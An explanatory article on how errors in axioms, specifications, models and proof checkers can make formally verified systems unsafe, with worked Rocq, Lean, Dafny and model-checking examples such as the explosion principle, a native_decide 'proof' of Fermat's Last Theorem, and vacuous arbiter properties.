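# How small errors in axioms and specifications undermine formal verification

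## What does a formal proof about a system establish?

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a model of a system satisfies a specification. The system may be a program, a chip design or a communication protocol. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and the specification states precisely what the system must do. Engineers have used the method on operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. The result is a theorem that depends on its premises. A small error in a premise or in the specification can leave the system unprotected even though the proof is valid.

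### A sorting function

A function that sorts a list of numbers is small enough to show all the parts. The version below is in Rocq (formerly Coq), a language for writing programs and proofs about them. It follows *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*.

```
Fixpoint insert (x : nat) (l : list nat) : list nat :=
  match l with
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: rest => if x <=? y then x :: l else y :: insert x rest
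  end.
```

Fixpoint sort (l : list nat) : list nat :=
  match l with
  | [] => []
  | y :: rest => insert y (sort rest)
  end.
```

The type `nat` holds the whole numbers from zero up, `[]` is the empty list, and `y :: rest` is a list whose first element is `y`. To insert `x`, the program goes through the list until it finds a number at least as large as `x`, and puts `x` in front of it. To sort a list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest the same way, and inserts the first number into the result. Given `[3; 1; 2]`, it sorts the rest into `[1; 2]` and then inserts the 3 at the end.

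The specification has two halves. The output must be in order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input:

```
Definition correct_sort (f : list nat -> list nat) :=
  forall l, sorted (f l) /\ Permutation l (f l).
```

Here `forall l` means "for every list" and `/\` means "and". The second half excludes a function that returns a sorted list unrelated to its input. It also requires repeats to match, so `[1; 2]` is not a rearrangement of `[1; 1; 2]`. The word `sorted` needs a definition too. In the textbook, the empty list and every one-element list are sorted, and a longer list is sorted if its first element is at most its second and everything after the first is sorted. Another definition compares the elements at every pair of positions, adjacent or not, and students prove as an exercise that the two definitions agree.

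The textbook tests its code on one list, the first eleven digits of pi, and the code sorts it correctly. The proof shows that the code sorts every list. It uses induction, following the way the program calls itself. The empty list is already sorted. For any other list, assume that `sort` handles every shorter list correctly. `sort` then inserts a single number into a sorted list, so the proof must show that the result of `insert` is sorted and contains exactly the original elements and the new number. A second induction, along the list that `insert` goes through, proves this. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, draws the same contrast between tests and proofs for lean-zip, a data compression program. Tests try selected inputs, while the proof that decompression restores the original holds for every input that its assumptions cover.

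TimSort shows how much that difference can matter. It was the default sorting algorithm of Java, Android and Python when de Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to prove the Java version correct with KeY, a verification tool for Java programs. They could not, because the code had a bug that made it crash on certain inputs. De Gouw and de Boer estimated that billions of computers, phones and cloud services used TimSort. The smallest input that triggers the crash has 67,108,864 elements, according to dj3500, a poster on the programming forum Codeforces. Hardly any ordinary test would contain an array of that size.

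### The conditional form of every result

Write A for the axioms, E for the environment assumptions, M for the model and S for the specification. Every result of formal verification then has the form

**if A and E hold, then M satisfies S.**

An axiom is a statement that the proof may use without proving it. An environment assumption is a condition on inputs, hardware or surroundings that the proof takes as given. The physical machine does not appear in the formula. The proof does not establish that the machine behaves like the model M, that the specification S captures what the machine's owners wanted, or that the axioms A and environment assumptions E are true. People have to support those claims by other means, such as review, measurement and testing.

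A proof about a single function has the same conditional form. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)* requires that the list passed to `insert` is already sorted. This is a precondition, which must hold before the code runs. The postconditions, which must hold afterward, are that the result is sorted and is a rearrangement of the old list with the new element added. If the precondition fails, the proof doesn't guarantee the postconditions. For example, inserting 2 into `[3; 1]` gives `[2; 3; 1]`, which isn't sorted. Filliâtre's version also sorts elements of any type, provided that their ordering obeys certain axioms, including that for any two elements, one is less than or equal to the other.

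A proof this small would fit on paper, but larger ones need software, which people must then trust. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program for writing and checking proofs. Most of its code helps to find proofs, and bugs in that code do no harm because a small component called the kernel rechecks every step and alone decides whether to accept the result. Other verifiers rely on an SMT solver, a program that automatically checks whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. A solver saves the user much work, but the user must usually trust a large body of intricate code, because no small kernel rechecks the answer.

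Proof assistants can also report which axioms a theorem depends on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records an audit in which the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Any other axiom used anywhere in their proofs would have appeared in the audit's list, but such a list cannot show whether an axiom is true or consistent with the rest.

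Everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, but that nobody has proved, makes up the trusted computing base. For the sorting function it includes the Rocq kernel, the compiler and the processor. For a real system it is longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers have proved its C code correct. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they list what remains:

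- about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up
- hardware that works to its specification, including correct handling of caches
- no device that overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly
- axioms of higher-order logic that do not contradict one another, and a prover that checked this proof correctly.

The proof used to assume that the compiler was correct. On some architectures, an automatic tool chain now verifies the compiler's output. It uses the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the developers consider less trustworthy than Isabelle. They advise anyone who doubts the result to worry about the hardware and the unproved code before the logic or the prover. The developers have a stake in the proof, but they have also done more than most to write down its premises.

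### Where an error can enter

An error can be in any part of the conditional, in the match between the model and the machine, or in the proof checker. The sorting function gives an example of each.

| Place of the error | Example | What happens to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent axiom | "The first element of a list always belongs to the list", although the empty list has no elements | Passes silently, and so could a proof of any other statement |
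| False but consistent axiom or assumption | "Of any two elements, one is at most the other", in a program that sorts floating-point numbers | Passes silently; the guarantee lapses when the value "not a number" turns up |
| Wrong specification | "The same numbers occur in input and output", with no count of repeats | Passes silently if the specification demands too little, fails visibly if it demands what the code cannot do |
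| Model that differs from the real system | Numbers of unlimited size in the proof, numbers of fixed size in the running program | Passes silently if the model leaves out a fault of the machine |
| Faulty checker | A kernel that accepts an argument with a gap in it | Passes silently |

The inconsistent axiom in the table is an easy mistake to make. Rocq functions must return a value for every input, so a function that fetches the first element of a list has to return some default value for the empty list. An author who forgets this case may well write the axiom. The axiom leads to a contradiction, and from a contradiction one can prove any statement, including that a broken sorting function is correct.

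The specification in the table is nearly right too. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a paper on another sorting algorithm, also describes rearrangement as mutual occurrence, which is exact for the lists it covers because they have no repeated elements. If lists can have repeats, a function that turns `[2; 1; 1]` into `[1; 2]` satisfies the specification even though it drops one of the 1s.

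*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between model and machine with the factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. The paper gives practically the same program text in Haskell and OCaml. For 30, the Haskell program returns 265252859812191058636308480000000 and the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when a result is too large. A proof that treats numbers as unbounded would be valid for both texts but would describe only the Haskell program. The seL4 developers acknowledge a similar gap in their proof that secrets do not leak. The proof covers the channels in the model, but the model omits timing, from which an attacker may also learn something.

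Whether an error gets noticed depends on whether it makes the theorem harder or easier to prove. If it makes the theorem harder to prove, the proof gets stuck and somebody looks for the reason. For example, if the definition of `sorted` uses `<` instead of `≤`, no function can meet the specification, because `[1; 1]` has no strictly increasing rearrangement, and the author soon finds the mistake. In *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues describe a similar case in Java's other library sorting routine. The algorithm was correct, but a loop invariant in the source code, a condition that should be true at every pass through a loop, did not hold. Checkers can also err in this harmless direction. Sutherland reports that an older version of one independent checker rejected the Riemann proof only because it did not support a construction the proof used, and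 a newer version accepted the proof.

Writing a proof exposes errors in the premises that make the theorem harder to prove, but not errors that make it easier, because those don't obstruct the work. A successful check is therefore weak evidence that the premises are correct, even when it is excellent evidence that the reasoning is valid.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Formal verification was rare for decades because experts needed years to verify a modest program, and in those years they reread their specifications many times. AI systems have reduced this labor. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), by a team from Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem, reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026)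 gives the volume in its title. The guarantees are still conditional. According to RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, they cover single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a modelled version of Linux, and only the properties and inputs specified in each proof.

Companies are now building products on this ability. According to Metz in The New York Times, the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify ordinary software with Lean. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million and a competitor, Harmonic, has raised $295 million.

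Pure mathematics is the easier case for such tools. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) based its full confidence in Alpöge's proof on four checks: the formal statement was right, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. The statement is only a few lines long and was already in Lean's mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. There is also no machine whose behaviour could differ from the model. Ordinary software has no such agreed statement, so someone must write one and also model the processor, the operating system and the users.

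Google DeepMind's researchers used AI agents to verify the messaging app Signal's encryption code. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to match the program's instructions to its formal model, but the researchers say in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that they put most of their effort into specifications. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) let agents construct the proofs for parts of a compression library over 1,595 working sessions, but humans kept the final say over models and specifications. Some companies want to automate that part too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

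## Why can one wrong axiom make every statement provable?

A contradiction in the axioms spreads to everything else. In ordinary logic, anyone who can prove a statement P and also its opposite, not-P, can go on to prove any statement Q at all, even one that has nothing to do with P. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The derivation takes four lines:

1. P. (The axioms give this.)
2. Not P. (The axioms give this too.)
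3. P or Q. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true as soon as one side is.)
4. Q. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, because one of the two sides holds and it isn't P.)

Programmers make the step to line 4 all the time, for example when they know that a list is either empty or has a first element, check that it isn't empty, and conclude that it has a first element. But Q can be any statement, including "this sorting function is correct" and "this sorting function is incorrect".

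### One missing condition

The function `pred` (for predecessor) should return the number just before a given one. Suppose an author declares it without defining it, and writes an axiom for what it does: pred(n) + 1 = n for every natural number n. The axiom is right for 1, 2, 3 and every number after that. At n = 0 it becomes pred(0) + 1 = 0, and no natural number gives 0 when you add 1 to it. So the axiom gives P, the laws of arithmetic give not-P, and the rest follows. In Rocq, with the usual libraries loaded and `correct_sort` defined as before:

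```
Axiom pred : nat -> nat.
Axiom pred_spec : forall n, pred n + 1 = n.

Theorem anything : forall P : Prop, P.
Proof.
  intro P. exfalso.
  pose proof (pred_spec 0). lia.
Qed.

Definition lose_all (l : list nat) : list nat := [].

Theorem verified : correct_sort lose_all.
Proof. exact (anything _). Qed.
```

The proof of `anything` applies the axiom to 0, and `lia`, a procedure for simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction. The function `lose_all` ignores its input and returns the empty list, yet it now has a machine-checked proof that it sorts. Any other function of the same type could be proved to sort in the same way.

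Adding the condition that n is greater than 0 repairs the axiom, which becomes `forall n, n > 0 -> pred n + 1 = n`. The new version is consistent because a function satisfies it, such as the one that subtracts 1 from every positive number and returns 0 for 0. Anything that follows from the axiom must be true of that function, and a statement and its negation can't both be true of it.

Contradictory axioms also undermine verifiers that use an SMT solver. These verifiers use the solver to search for a counterexample, a situation in which all the axioms hold but the program violates its specification. If the solver shows that none exists, the program passes. Contradictory axioms cannot all hold in any situation, so even an incorrect program has no counterexample.

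This has happened in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In June 2008, its axioms about sequences contained a contradiction that was discovered more than a year later, according to Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller (2021), in *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)*. One axiom required lengths to be at least zero, but another described an operation that builds a sequence of any requested length, including a negative one. Adding a precondition that the requested length is not negative removes the contradiction. It went unnoticed for so long partly because a solver applies a general axiom only when a matching expression appears in the problem, and nothing had triggered this one. To test their detection method, Bugariu and her co-authors assembled 17 inconsistent sets of axioms from Dafny and two other verifiers,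 F* and Gobra. Gobra's team had spent a week identifying some of the inconsistencies in their axioms.

Efremov (2017) found another missing condition in *ACSL by Example*, a text on specifying C programs. The text describes a function Count(a, m, n, v), which counts how often the value v occurs in array a from position m to position n − 1. One axiom makes the count 0 when n ≤ m, since the section is then empty. Another adds 1 to the count when the section grows by a position that holds v, but it doesn't require the section to start at or before that position. Suppose m = 0 and v is at position −1, just before the array. The first axiom makes Count(a, 0, −1, v) and Count(a, 0, 0, v) both 0, but the second makes them differ by 1. Efremov used a test program to prove 0 == 1 from these axioms.

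He suggested adding the condition m < n as a repair, but it should be m ≤ n, because with m < n the axioms no longer determine the count for a section of one element. A proof that needs that count would get stuck, which is a less serious problem than an inconsistency.

### False but consistent

An axiom can also be false of the real system without contradicting the other axioms. Suppose the axioms for a network driver set its buffer size at 4,096 bytes when the real buffer has 2,048. A 4,096-byte buffer is possible, so 0 = 1 remains unprovable, and the error affects only the theorems that depend on the false axiom. The proof that the driver never writes past the end of the buffer can't be relied on, but a proof that it sends packets in order still holds if it doesn't use the buffer size.

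Whether a false axiom is also contradictory depends on what else the theory contains. Programs on the Ethereum blockchain use a hash function, Keccak-256, to decide where to store data. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, calls the axiom that two different inputs never give the same output "convenient and false". The function turns inputs of any length into 256 bits, so there are more inputs than outputs and some inputs must collide. *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same point about another hash function, SHA512. The Certora Prover, a verifier for Ethereum programs, replaces the hash with an arbitrary function that never collides. Such functions exist for a limited set of inputs, so the assumption is consistent, though false of the real hash. But a theory that defines the real Keccak-256 on inputs of every length can prove that collisions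 exist. Adding the axiom to that theory creates a contradiction and makes every statement provable, even if nobody has found an actual collision.

Axioms about things already defined are therefore especially risky. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, show a naive attempt to build the integers in Rocq from two copies of the natural numbers, one marked plus and one marked minus. This produces two zeros, so the developer adds an axiom that plus 0 equals minus 0. Rocq's rules for such types already imply that a value marked plus never equals one marked minus, so the axiom contradicts this and makes everything provable. In the Rocq forum thread *Inversion of an axiom is bad*, a user who had made much the same mistake with a small language of expressions asked how to guard against it. The reply was that the only sure protection is to use no axioms,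 or to exhibit a mathematical structure in which they all hold, which is "incredibly hard".

A middle way is to state the assumption inside the theorem that needs it. Baek's theorem about withdrawals from a widely used Ethereum contract assumes only that the storage keys touched in a given history don't collide. Anyone who has the history can check this by computing finitely many hashes. If the condition fails, the theorem doesn't apply to that history, but the rest of the library is unaffected.

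A contradiction can be detected because it makes both a statement and its negation provable. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes an AI model that noticed one while solving a puzzle about whether one Rockie is a turtle. The model added axioms that no animal belongs to two of the species involved, found that the solver then refuted both answers, and removed the axioms. A false but consistent axiom about the buffer gives no such signal, so somebody has to compare it with the buffer itself.

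### Why definitions are safer

Defining `pred` instead of adding an axiom about it would have exposed the error. If the definition is pred(0) = 0 and pred(n + 1) = n, then "pred(n) + 1 = n" needs a proof, and the proof fails at n = 0, where it would require 1 = 0.

A definition is safe because it only abbreviates something one could already say. Tuerk (2017), in *Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) Course*, calls an extension of a theory conservative if everything provable in the extended theory was provable in the original one. This applies to statements in the original vocabulary, since the new word does not exist in the original theory. Suppose someone proved 0 = 1 using the new definition of `pred`. Replacing `pred` with its definition at every step would give a proof of 0 = 1 that never mentions `pred`, so the original theory must already have been contradictory.

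The same reasoning is used to defend x/0 = 0, a convention in Isabelle and several other proof assistants that shocks many newcomers. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, argues that at worst the symbol stands for a well-defined operation other than ordinary division. Theorems that don't mention division are unaffected. Some laws become simpler. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds without a condition, though x/x = 1 still requires x ≠ 0. No contradiction arises because the axioms for numbers, as Wayne sets them out, guarantee an inverse only for numbers other than 0. An axiom that x · (1/x) = 1 for every x would repeat the `pred` mistake, because setting x = 0 would give 0 = 1.

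A definition can still change the meaning of a theorem. In a mailing-list exchange between Kerber, Röhler and Paulson, Röhler worried that the convention might make results unreliable. Paulson's own example illustrates the risk: "1/x is nonzero for all real x" looks true, but it is false in Isabelle because 1/0 is 0. The same problem can occur in a specification. "Requests divided by servers is less than 100" is a sensible limit on load, but under this convention it holds when every server is down. The operator has then proved something he didn't mean, even though neither the logic nor the definition is at fault. PVS and some other proof assistants can instead restrict division to nonzero divisors, which requires a small extra proof wherever someone divides.

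In *The concept of definition*, Paulson (2025) recommends testing a new definition by proving basic facts about it, including what it should exclude. He also recalls that in 2015 Kunčar and Popescu found that Isabelle accepted a circular pair of definitions. One introduced a type whose members were the value True and a truth value c. The other defined c as "this type has more than one member". If c is true, the type has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true. Isabelle had let users declare a constant and define it later, and its checks missed the loop. The 2016 version closed the gap, and no existing user project was lost. In *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL*, Kunčar and Popescu (2018) treat definitions as abbreviations that one should be able to compile away.

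Some designers of automatic verifiers have drawn the same conclusion. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) contrasts two verifiers, Dafny and Verus. Dafny states all the facts about its built-in sequences, sets and maps as axioms, even some that follow from others. Verus starts from far fewer axioms and proves the remaining facts, so there are fewer places for an error like the one in 2008.

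### A very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The theorem concerns whole-number solutions of equations, but the proof was about cutting up a string of text. Lean's editor still displayed two blue check marks next to it.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how the trick uses a disagreement between two versions of a Lean string function. For some Lean functions, proofs refer to a logical definition, while running programs use faster compiled code that is supposed to give the same results. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the string function's logical definition sensibly returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

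This bug could affect proofs because Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that settles a question by running compiled code and then adds the answer as an axiom. The proof used the logical definition to show that the slice was empty, then used `native_decide` to show that the same slice contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction in one more step. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault. It correctly applied its rules to an axiom that contradicted a definition.

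The problem showed up when Trail of Bits had Lean print the axioms the theorem used. The list contained the three standard ones and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom like this for each `native_decide` computation, while older versions used a single one, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a real formalization of the theorem, which took Claude about eleven days and uses only the three standard axioms. Both proofs get the same check marks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks mean that the kernel accepted a proof from the axioms declared in the file and its imports, so they are only as reliable as those axioms.

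Baek reports that Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms can miss ones that the proof reaches through certain imported types. Baek therefore wrote a separate script to trace every dependency in the library.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety side of the bug about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch five days later. It was at least the third such mismatch in a year. Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, had derived a contradiction from a constant that the kernel evaluated to 18446744073709551615 and the compiled code evaluated to 1. Two months later cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, derived one by summing the list 1, 2, 3. The logical definition gave 6, but the compiled code gave 0 because the stop position was set to 5 for a three-element list. The same kind of mismatch can occur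 in any function that has a separate compiled version.

People still use the shortcut because the alternative can be too slow. *PBLean* (2026) presents a tool that checks solver-produced proofs in Lean, with or without the shortcut. It can check proofs with thousands of steps by trusting compiled code, but only small cases otherwise. GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, lists three AI systems that had produced proofs with the shortcut, considers most of these uses benign, and suggests accepting each such proof only after a person or an AI has found a second one without it.

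### Why a consistency proof has to come from outside

A proof assistant cannot rule out an inconsistency in its axioms by proving them consistent itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G", where T is the system. If T proved G, it would also prove "T proves G", because a proof is a finite object that T can check. But "T proves G" is the opposite of G, so T would be inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G. This argument can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

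By the principle of explosion, an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A system's proof of its own consistency is therefore little evidence that it is consistent.

So the assurance has to come from elsewhere. HOL, the logic behind Isabelle's main library, is a typical case. *U3 Theory Extensions* (Wolff, 2019) explains that one can establish HOL's consistency only relative to another system, usually standard set theory, by interpreting HOL's statements in that system and checking that its axioms are true there. Confidence in set theory rests in turn on generations of mathematicians having used it without finding a contradiction. I don't think this should worry an engineer much, because the contradictions described above came from axioms about lengths and counts, from compiled code and from a gap in the checks on definitions, not from the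 base logic.

The outside argument that an engineer's own axioms are consistent can be quite simple. Jaeger and Hardin point out that nobody can implement an inconsistent specification, so any implementation that provably meets a specification, even a dummy one, shows that the specification is consistent. Without an implementation, the tools may not warn of a contradiction. In the B method, an approach to developing software by proof, they wrote a specification with a variable equal to both 0 and 1, and most B tools would report it as "100% proven". The contradiction would surface when a developer had to supply a value for the variable. But at some levels the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, require a formal specification of the security policy but not a formal implementation, so a developer may never have to supply that value.

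### Logics that block explosion

Another response is to change the logic. Paraconsistent logics allow contradictions but don't let everything follow from them. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, for example, a statement can be true, false or both, and an inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are each true or both to a conclusion that is only false. Let P be both true and false, and let Q be only false. Then not-P and "P or Q" are also both true and false, so the step to Q at line 4 of the derivation is invalid.

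Rejecting line 4 means giving up a step that programmers use all the time. Most verifiers take "if P then Q" to mean "not P, or Q", so rejecting line 4 also rules out going from P and "if P then Q" to Q. Some paraconsistent logics restore these steps for statements marked as consistent, but then somebody has to know which statements to mark.

Paraconsistent logic also protects less than it seems to. Multiplying both sides of Efremov's 0 = 1 by any number x gives 0 = x, so all numbers are equal, and this argument doesn't use explosion. Every list of numbers is then in order, so a "sorting" function that returns its input unchanged meets the specification. SMT-based verifiers would also need rebuilding, because they prove a statement by showing that its negation leads to a contradiction, which no longer proves the statement in a logic that tolerates contradictions. Paraconsistent logic makes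 more sense for a database merged from conflicting records, where people need answers but nobody can repair every entry, than for an axiom with a missing condition, which can simply be repaired.

One widely used tool works despite having contradictory axioms, even though it uses ordinary logic. Bugariu and her co-authors found that the axioms for maps in Boogie, the language into which Dafny translates its programs, are deliberately inconsistent in the form the solver receives. Boogie's type system prevents the solver from combining them in a way that produces a contradiction, so the verifier's results remain valid. With a different search strategy, the solver could use the same axioms to prove an incorrect program correct.

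## How can a proof succeed and say nothing?

With consistent axioms, nobody can prove that a broken sorting function sorts. But a valid proof can still be worthless if the statement it proves is easier to satisfy than its author believes. The statement may depend on a condition that is never true, or it may leave out half of what the author wanted.

### Requests that never come

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection. A device raises a signal, `req`, to ask for the connection, and the arbiter answers with another signal, `grant`. The obvious specification is that every request is eventually granted. Engineers usually check such a property with a model checker, a program that explores every state a finite model can reach and either confirms the property or produces a run that violates it. In the notation of these tools, the property is

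**AG (req → AF grant)**

where AG means "in every state the system can reach" and AF means "at some point on every path from here".

The model also needs an environment assumption about the devices. Suppose the author assumes that a device sends a request only when the connection is marked idle. In the model, the mark starts at 0 (not idle) and changes to 1 only when a transfer finishes. But no transfer can finish before one has started, and none starts without a request, so the mark stays at 0 and no device ever sends a request. The model checker confirms the property. It would also confirm it for an arbiter with a cut grant wire, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Such a proof is valid but vacuous, meaning that the statement holds trivially.

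Beer and colleagues gave the first formal definition of vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, restate it roughly as follows. Let φ be a property that holds in a model K, and let ψ be a subformula of φ (a part that is itself a formula). Then φ is vacuous in ψ if φ still holds in K whatever formula replaces ψ.

For the arbiter, ψ is `AF grant`. Since `req` is false in every reachable state, the implication is true whatever follows the arrow. The model also satisfies `AG (req → AG ¬grant)`, which means that no grant ever comes after a request.

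If ψ occurs only once, it is enough to test the replacement that makes the property hardest to satisfy. When ψ is to the right of the arrow, that replacement is "false". The property becomes AG (req → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If this version holds, so do all the others, because they are easier to satisfy. If it fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request, which shows that the original property applies to at least one request.

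For a subformula before the arrow, the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy is "true". Replacing `req` with "true" gives AG AF grant, which means that grants keep coming whether or not any device requests one. An arbiter that keeps offering the connection to each device in turn satisfies this formula. Its proof is therefore vacuous in `req` by the definition, even though the arbiter may be exactly what the engineers wanted.

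When a subformula occurs more than once, the definition's result can also depend on irrelevant details of the model. For example, AG (p → AX p), where AX means "in every next state", requires p to stay true once it is true. If p is always true and the model records nothing else, all states look alike, so any formula that replaces p keeps the same value from one state to the next, and the property counts as vacuous. If the model also includes a clock bit that alternates between 0 and 1, replacing p with that bit makes the property false. The property then no longer counts as vacuous, even though p behaves as before. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that such irrelevant additions don't affect and that agrees with the older one whenever the subformula occurs once, as in the arbiter example.

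### How often it happened at IBM

Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, each pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

The 20% is a share of formulas, not of designs. It describes first runs, before engineers had corrected anything, so it can't be used to estimate how many vacuous proofs remained at the end of a project. It also summarizes one laboratory's experience with hardware in the 1990s, which makes it a poor guide to the rate in software today.

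Later studies weakened the claim that every case pointed to a real problem. According to *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty, Fisman and colleagues, 2015), engineers in those studies did not regard every vacuity they found as a problem. The arbiter that grants in turn shows how that can happen. Ben-David, who also worked on the 1997 paper, and her co-authors therefore recommend looking for a narrower fault, which extends the case of a condition that never comes true. In their experience, that fault always indicated a mistake.

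In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) analysed four existing Dafny code bases, which together contained about 22,800 proof goals, and got 707 warnings. Most concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, and about 170 concerned contradictory assumptions or impossible cases. Of those, 31 were deliberate proofs by contradiction, and 69 came from an inconsistency in Dafny's own background axioms, which its developers have since fixed. This count is quite different from IBM's, but the two aren't comparable, because Tomb and Joshi examined code that programmers had already verified and IBM's engineers were running new designs for the first time.

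### Conditions that no input meets

A function's precondition can make a proof vacuous in the same way as an assumption about devices. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for its verifier of Ethereum programs, gives a minimal case, a rule that requires x to be both greater than 2 and less than 1. The rule passes whatever the program does. If the author meant to exclude the values 1 and 2, the correction is one line:

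```
require x > 2;  require x < 1;     // as written: no such x
require x > 2 || x < 1;            // corrected: "||" means "or"
```

Real cases are harder to spot. Another rule in the manual checks that depositing money and then transferring it leaves the recipient with a positive balance. Every call to an Ethereum program carries a payment, possibly zero, and the rule uses one variable, `e`, for the circumstances of both calls:

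```
deposit(e, amount);   transfer(e, recipient, amount);    // as written
deposit(e1, amount);  transfer(e2, recipient, amount);   // corrected
```

In this program, `deposit` aborts if the payment is zero and `transfer` aborts if it isn't. With the same payment in both calls, one of them always aborts, so no run reaches the final check. Each line of the rule looks reasonable, and a reader can see the contradiction only by reading the lines together with the code of both functions.

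"For all" statements have a similar weakness, because they are always true when the collection is empty. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a checker for published results that accepted a false total because it compared the total with an empty data file and found no mismatch.

### Requirements that leave something out

A specification can also apply to every input and still require too little. Without its second half, the sorting function's specification reads:

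```
forall l, sorted (f l)                           (* as written *)
forall l, sorted (f l) /\ Permutation l (f l)    (* corrected *)
```

The function `lose_all`, which returns the empty list for every input, satisfies the first version of the specification. This time the proof needs no contradictory axiom, only the fact that the empty list is sorted.

Tomb and Joshi give a more natural example, a binary search in Dafny, which looks for a number `k` in a sorted array `a` by repeatedly halving the range. It has no postcondition, so Dafny checks only that the program never reads outside the array. One could change the return statements to return any number at all and the program would still pass. Suppose its author now adds postconditions for the result `r`, where −1 is supposed to mean "not found":

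```
ensures r >= 0  ==> r < |a| && a[r] == k    // fine
ensures r == -1 ==> k !in a                 // as written
ensures r < 0   ==> k !in a                 // corrected
```

A function that always returns −2 satisfies the first two lines because −2 is neither at least 0 nor equal to −1, so neither line's requirement applies. If the third line replaced the second, the function would fail on any array that contains `k`.

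Other mistakes involve a single wrong symbol or the right symbols in the wrong order. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| Mistake | As written | Corrected | What wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" for "and" | `sorted (f l) ∨ Permutation l (f l)` | `sorted (f l) ∧ Permutation l (f l)` | A function that returns its input unchanged |
| "If" for "and" | `∃ s, server s → up s` | `∃ s, server s ∧ up s` | A network with every server down, if it also contains a printer |
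| Misplaced bracket | `(AG req) → AF grant` | `AG (req → AF grant)` | An arbiter that never grants anything, if `req` is ever off |
| Swapped quantifiers | `∀ r, ∃ t, delay r ≤ t` | `∃ t, ∀ r, delay r ≤ t` | An arbiter whose delays grow without limit |

It is easy to write a property that is always true when translating from English. "No guests or banned users" can turn into "role ≠ guest or role ≠ banned", which is true of everyone because nobody's role equals both. The correct version uses "and". Certora gives a simpler example, x < 2 or x ≥ 2. A property like this is true in every system, so its author could discover the mistake before there is any system to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), deals with this stage, when engineers have written the properties but not yet built the system.

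A specification meant to require that some server is up might mistakenly say "there is something such that, if it is a server, it is up". A printer satisfies this, because the "if" statement is true of anything that isn't a server. The correct version is "there is something that is a server and is up". "There is" nearly always needs "and"; "if" belongs with "for every", as in "for every machine, if it is a server, it is up".

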